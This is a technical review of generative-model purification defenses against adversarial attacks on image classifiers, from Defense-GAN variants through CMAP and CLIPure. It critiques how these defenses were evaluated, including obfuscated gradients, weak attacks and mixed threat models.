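The pairs raised accuracy at the training limit by 4.4 points over TRADES. The result at a limit of 2.5 is harder to believe. None of the three classifiers had trained against perturbations that large, yet the new one lost only one point while the other two lost 14 and 22. Athalye and colleagues listed an attack that barely improves with a larger limit as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps changed the results by less than a point, but extra steps don't help if the gradient is misleading. The published tests include no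 black-box attack and no attack with unlimited distortion, either of which could have exposed the problem.

The generator's contribution is also uncertain. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of a local minimum, so that further adversarial training reaches a better one. If so, a random change to the weights might work too, but they don't report testing this.

On CelebA, they trained a gender classifier on pairs and repeated the search. The share of valid pairs with differing labels fell from 57% to 22%. The average divergence between the two outputs, a more informative measure, fell from 2.47 to 0.08. A divergence of 0.08 is roughly the difference between being 60% confident that a face is male and 60% confident that it is female. The new classifier was unsure about ambiguous faces, which the old one had classified confidently but inconsistently.

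Training on pairs also made the classifier more tolerant of reconstruction errors. Both versions were 97% accurate on clean faces without projection. With projection, accuracy fell to 84% for the ordinary classifier and 90% for the retrained one. Under PGD with a per-pixel limit of 0.05, the accuracies with projection were 70% and 84%. However, Jalal and colleagues do not explain how the PGD attack obtained a gradient through the projection, or report how a system with a retrained classifier performs against their noise-averaged attack.

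### Choosing the class whose generator fits best

Another way to deal with a classifier that mislabels generated images is to remove it. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a conditional generator G(z, c), which receives a class c as well as a random code and draws an image of that class. To classify an image x, their method searches for the best match in every class and computes

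s_c(x) = min over z of [ ‖G(z, c) − x‖₂ − β · log P(z) ]

The class with the lowest score becomes the label. P(z) is the code's probability under the Gaussian distribution used in training, so the second term penalizes improbable codes. Without it, accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell from 97.5% to 86.7%, presumably because improbable codes let the generator produce a close match in the wrong class.

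The design provides a guarantee that Alirezaei and Tasdizen do not state. For any fixed code, changing x by δ changes the distance to the generated image by at most ‖δ‖₂ and does not change the penalty, so each class's minimum also changes by at most ‖δ‖₂. If the correct class wins by a margin of m, no perturbation shorter than m/2 can change the label. For example, if the correct class scores 2 and the runner-up scores 5, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 1.5.

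This approach replaces Defense-GAN's unstated premise with the requirement that the generator be unable to draw a convincing 9 close to a real 4. Giving each class its own range also avoids the problem that Jang and colleagues described, in which a single connected range joins the classes. However, the guarantee depends on the search finding the true minimum. If the search misses the best picture in the correct class, the defense can still give the wrong label.

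Alirezaei and Tasdizen claim that their method does not obfuscate gradients, and the mathematics supports them. At the best code the search has zero slope, so a small change to x affects the score only through the distance. The gradient of the score is

(x − G(z_c, c)) / ‖x − G(z_c, c)‖₂

where z_c is the best code for class c. This vector always has length one, and computing it requires no derivative of the search. The attacker can simply treat the generated image as fixed. In Defense-GAN, by contrast, x affects the label only through the projected image, so the attacker needs the projection's derivative.

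They also say that BPDA does not apply to their method because replacing the projection with the identity would give a gradient of zero. The identity does give a zero gradient, but BPDA allows other substitutes, including a constant image, which gives exactly the gradient above.

Their results also fit the claim. The table gives accuracy under attacks of up to ε = 0.3 per pixel, with ten restarts of 200 steps for each class. The black-box column has one figure for each of two substitute networks.

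| Dataset | Clean | Black-box FGSM | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5% | 96.1% and 95.6% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.5% | 77.6% and 72.1% | 41.8% | 36.9% |

White-box attacks do more damage than black-box attacks, as expected, whereas the original Defense-GAN results showed the reverse. The white-box figures are still only upper bounds on robustness. PGD improves on one-step FGSM by less than a point on MNIST, a small gain for an iterative attack. One possible reason is that the attack's loss averages over all the wrong classes, so the gradient can point toward several digits at once. Targeting the closest wrong class might require less distortion. Averaging over the random starting codes, which the paper does not mention, could also help.

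Even with these attacks, conditional inversion was less robust than adversarial training, for which the paper lists 92.0% on MNIST and 71.7% on Fashion-MNIST under PGD. Alirezaei and Tasdizen also compare their white-box results with 55% for Defense-GAN under BPDA on MNIST. That number appears to come from Athalye and colleagues, who limited l2 distortion, so the comparison mixes two threat models.

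The method is also slow. With ten classes, ten restarts per class and 200 steps per restart, it takes 20,000 gradient steps per image, ten times as many as Defense-GAN's standard setting, and more classes require more steps.

### Starting the search with an encoder

Samangouei and Chellappa, who helped create Defense-GAN, worked on a repair that made the search faster and more reliable. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) describes this system, called InvGAN. It uses a trained encoder, a network that estimates an image's latent code in one pass, and starts the search from that estimate instead of from several random codes. This addresses the premise that the search recovers clean images well, but not the other premises.

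The encoder I learns only from generated images. The researchers draw a random code z, generate G(z) and train the encoder to recover z. The loss also penalizes differences between G(z) and the image generated from the estimated code, but ignores those below a threshold. A discriminator encourages sharp reconstructions, since minimizing pixel distance alone tends to blur them.

Lin and colleagues prove that an encoder that works on its training codes will also work on new ones, given enough samples and a smooth encoder and generator. The proof requires every new code to lie close to a training code. Two random codes of 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart, so meeting this requirement would take an infeasibly large number of samples. The theorem also covers only generated images, while the defense receives real images that an attacker may have altered.

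The encoder did help in practice, because the image with the closest pixels was often a worse picture of the object. On CIFAR-10 reconstructions, a direct search of 200 steps had a squared pixel error of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the encoder, but a classifier labelled only 44% of the direct search's images correctly, compared with 59% of the encoder's.

If the projection used only the encoder, it would be an ordinary network that an attacker could differentiate. Lin and colleagues kept the gradient steps, in part because these steps "offer security against common end-to-end attacks". InvGAN therefore still relied on the premise that Athalye and colleagues had attacked the year before. Alirezaei and Tasdizen make the same criticism of a similar encoder-assisted search that Huang, Tu and Xu proposed in 2019.

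The tests compared Defense-GAN with InvGAN, which ran one search of 1,000 steps. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) targeted the undefended classifier, and the researchers passed the resulting images through each defense. The other two attacks accounted for the projection. One used the gradient through the encoder and generator, and the other was BPDA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Defense | Clean | FGSM | CW | Encoder gradient | BPDA |
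|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 98 | 83 | 96 | 92 | 79 |
| MNIST | InvGAN | 99 | 78 | 99 | 92 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN | 81 | 34 | 80 | 54 | 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | InvGAN | 88 | 28 | 87 | 49 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defense-GAN | 44 | 43 | 44 | 44 | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | InvGAN | 66 | 60 | 58 | 61 | not given |
| CelebA | Defense-GAN | 89 | 88 | 88 | 89 | not given |
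| CelebA | InvGAN | 93 | 90 | 92 | 90 | not given |

The clean column includes the CIFAR-10 figure that earlier comparisons omitted. The undefended classifier was 95% accurate, and projection alone lowered accuracy by 51 points with Defense-GAN and 29 with InvGAN. A faster search therefore did not make the method usable on varied photographs.

The accuracies reported under attack are weak evidence of robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, one-step FGSM examples made against the undefended classifier lowered InvGAN's accuracy to 28%, while the two attacks that used knowledge of the defense left it at 49% and 71%. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is therefore at most 28%. Lin and colleagues give no distortion limits for the other two attacks, and different limits may explain part of the gap. The encoder-gradient attack was weak in any case, since it left even an undefended CelebA classifier at 96% accuracy.

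Lin and colleagues omitted BPDA results for CIFAR-10 and CelebA because the attack added intense noise to the images, and they inferred that InvGAN is hard to fool with small perturbations. But BPDA with the identity ignores the projection when computing gradients, so it makes some changes that the projection then removes. The intense noise may therefore only mean that this attack is inefficient. Lin and colleagues did not run the noise-averaged attack by Jalal and colleagues, which had appeared four months earlier.

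InvGAN also introduced a test for detecting attacks that measures how far projection moves an image in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92 or higher for all four attacks on MNIST. But for the encoder-gradient attack, it was 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CelebA, about as good as guessing.

### Resampling the details of an image

By 2024, researchers could use much better generators. *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (Serez, Cristani and colleagues, 2024) used models with several latent codes, such as StyleGAN2, a GAN, and NVAE, a large VAE, without further training. The early codes in these models control coarse features, such as the shape of a face, and the later ones control fine details.

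Their method doesn't look for the closest image in the range. An encoder estimates the codes of the input, and the defense mixes each one with a fresh random code:

zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · zᵢ(encoded) + αᵢ · zᵢ(random)

The weight αᵢ is small for the early codes and larger for the later ones. In one version with N codes numbered from 0, αᵢ = (i + 1)/N, so the last code is entirely random. The generator then produces an image with roughly the original coarse features and new details. This defense relies on perturbations affecting mostly details, rather than pointing out of the generator's range. An attacker could still look for small pixel changes that make the encoder encode the coarse features incorrectly.

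Serez and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the defense and averaged gradients over up to 32 random runs. This test is fairer than Defense-GAN's original one because the encoder and generator form an ordinary differentiable network. They attacked 100 images in each of three tasks with CW and with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest decision boundary.

On the face gender task, adversarial training with TRADES resisted these two attacks best, and all the purification methods performed about equally. On the tasks of recognizing 100 people and four types of car, a VAE trained specifically for defense generally did best, with the new method close behind. TRADES failed on the gender task under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, so the ranking depends on the attack.

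StyleGAN2 and its encoders still reconstructed clean photographs imperfectly, so Serez and colleagues used them for coarse tasks, such as distinguishing male from female faces, where the purified face could look very different from the original without changing the label. For recognizing people, they used NVAE, and they capped α at 0.7 because higher values reduced accuracy on clean images too much.

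### Searching the latent space of a consistency model

CMAP, a closer descendant of Defense-GAN, keeps the search but replaces the GAN with a consistency model, which turns random noise into a picture in a single step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*. It starts from ten random codes and improves each for 200 steps on CIFAR-10, for a total of 2,000 steps, the same as in Defense-GAN's standard setting.

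The search minimizes the average pixel difference and favors high structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Another term in the objective keeps the mean and spread of the ten codes close to those of the noise used in training. CMAP classifies all ten resulting images and takes a majority vote, whereas Defense-GAN keeps only the best match.

A consistency model's code has as many numbers as the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), so the argument that a low-dimensional range excludes most of a random perturbation no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a long search can reproduce the attacked image exactly, so the protection has to come from stopping early and from the penalty on the codes. With a weak penalty, accuracy was 91.5% on clean images and 65.1% under PGD, compared with 88.7% and 74.6% with the setting they chose.

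Zhang and colleagues also tried a GAN in the same system. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 45.8%, close to the 44% that Lin and colleagues found for Defense-GAN five years earlier. A VAE reached 92.8%. They blame the GAN's latent space, in which gradient descent is unstable and often ends at blurred or meaningless images. They cite the same weakness in the 2022 paper that introduced DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model.

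CMAP reached 78.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in the paper. But these attacks took their gradients from a simulated diffusion process and did not differentiate through CMAP's own search, so the result may overstate its robustness. Zhang and colleagues argue that perturbations "cannot directly influence the latent space optimization", although the attacked image enters the search's loss at every step.

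The results for larger perturbations suggest that the attacks were too weak:

| Defense and attack | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CMAP, PGD | 74.6% | 64.5% |
| CMAP, AutoAttack | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| DiffPure, PGD | 48.3% | 13.3% |
| DiffPure, AutoAttack | 64.9% | 21.4% |

Doubling the distortion limit raised CMAP's accuracy under AutoAttack by two points, which is within the variation between runs. A working attack should have lowered accuracy much further with the extra distortion, as happened against DiffPure.

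Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack for CMAP. It moves the codes of the clean image toward a classification error, then brings the generated images back within the distortion limit, much like the attack that Athalye and colleagues made inside the range. An image counts as broken if any of the ten results fools the defense. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 68%, lower than under either standard attack at 8/255. This attack doesn't differentiate through the defense's search either, or average over search error as Jalal and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues leave stronger white-box attacks to future work, so 68% is an upper bound on CMAP's robustness.

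### Later evaluations and Defense-GAN's reputation

The mistake in the original white-box tests recurred in *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies an image in the latent space of CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common form. The defense changes the image's representation in small gradient steps to make it more probable, then classifies the result. Each step already uses a gradient, so differentiating through the steps requires second derivatives. *CLIPure* reports in an appendix that the evaluation software did not track these second derivatives. The attacker therefore never received the full gradient, and *CLIPure* calls this "unintended gradient obfuscation" that concealed the defense's real vulnerability.

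Computing the full gradient has become more practical since 2018. Evaluators of diffusion-based defenses now use checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses exact gradients to attack defenses that purify images through many random steps.

Later papers describe Defense-GAN differently. Alirezaei and Tasdizen say that it relied on obfuscated gradients and that attackers had circumvented it. Serez and colleagues describe its search as an example of purification but don't mention that it was broken, though they cite Athalye and colleagues on the dangers of randomized defenses. The 2026 framework paper treats projection with GANs and VAEs as an early form of purification, and warns that purification methods in general are particularly vulnerable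 when attackers compute gradients accurately.
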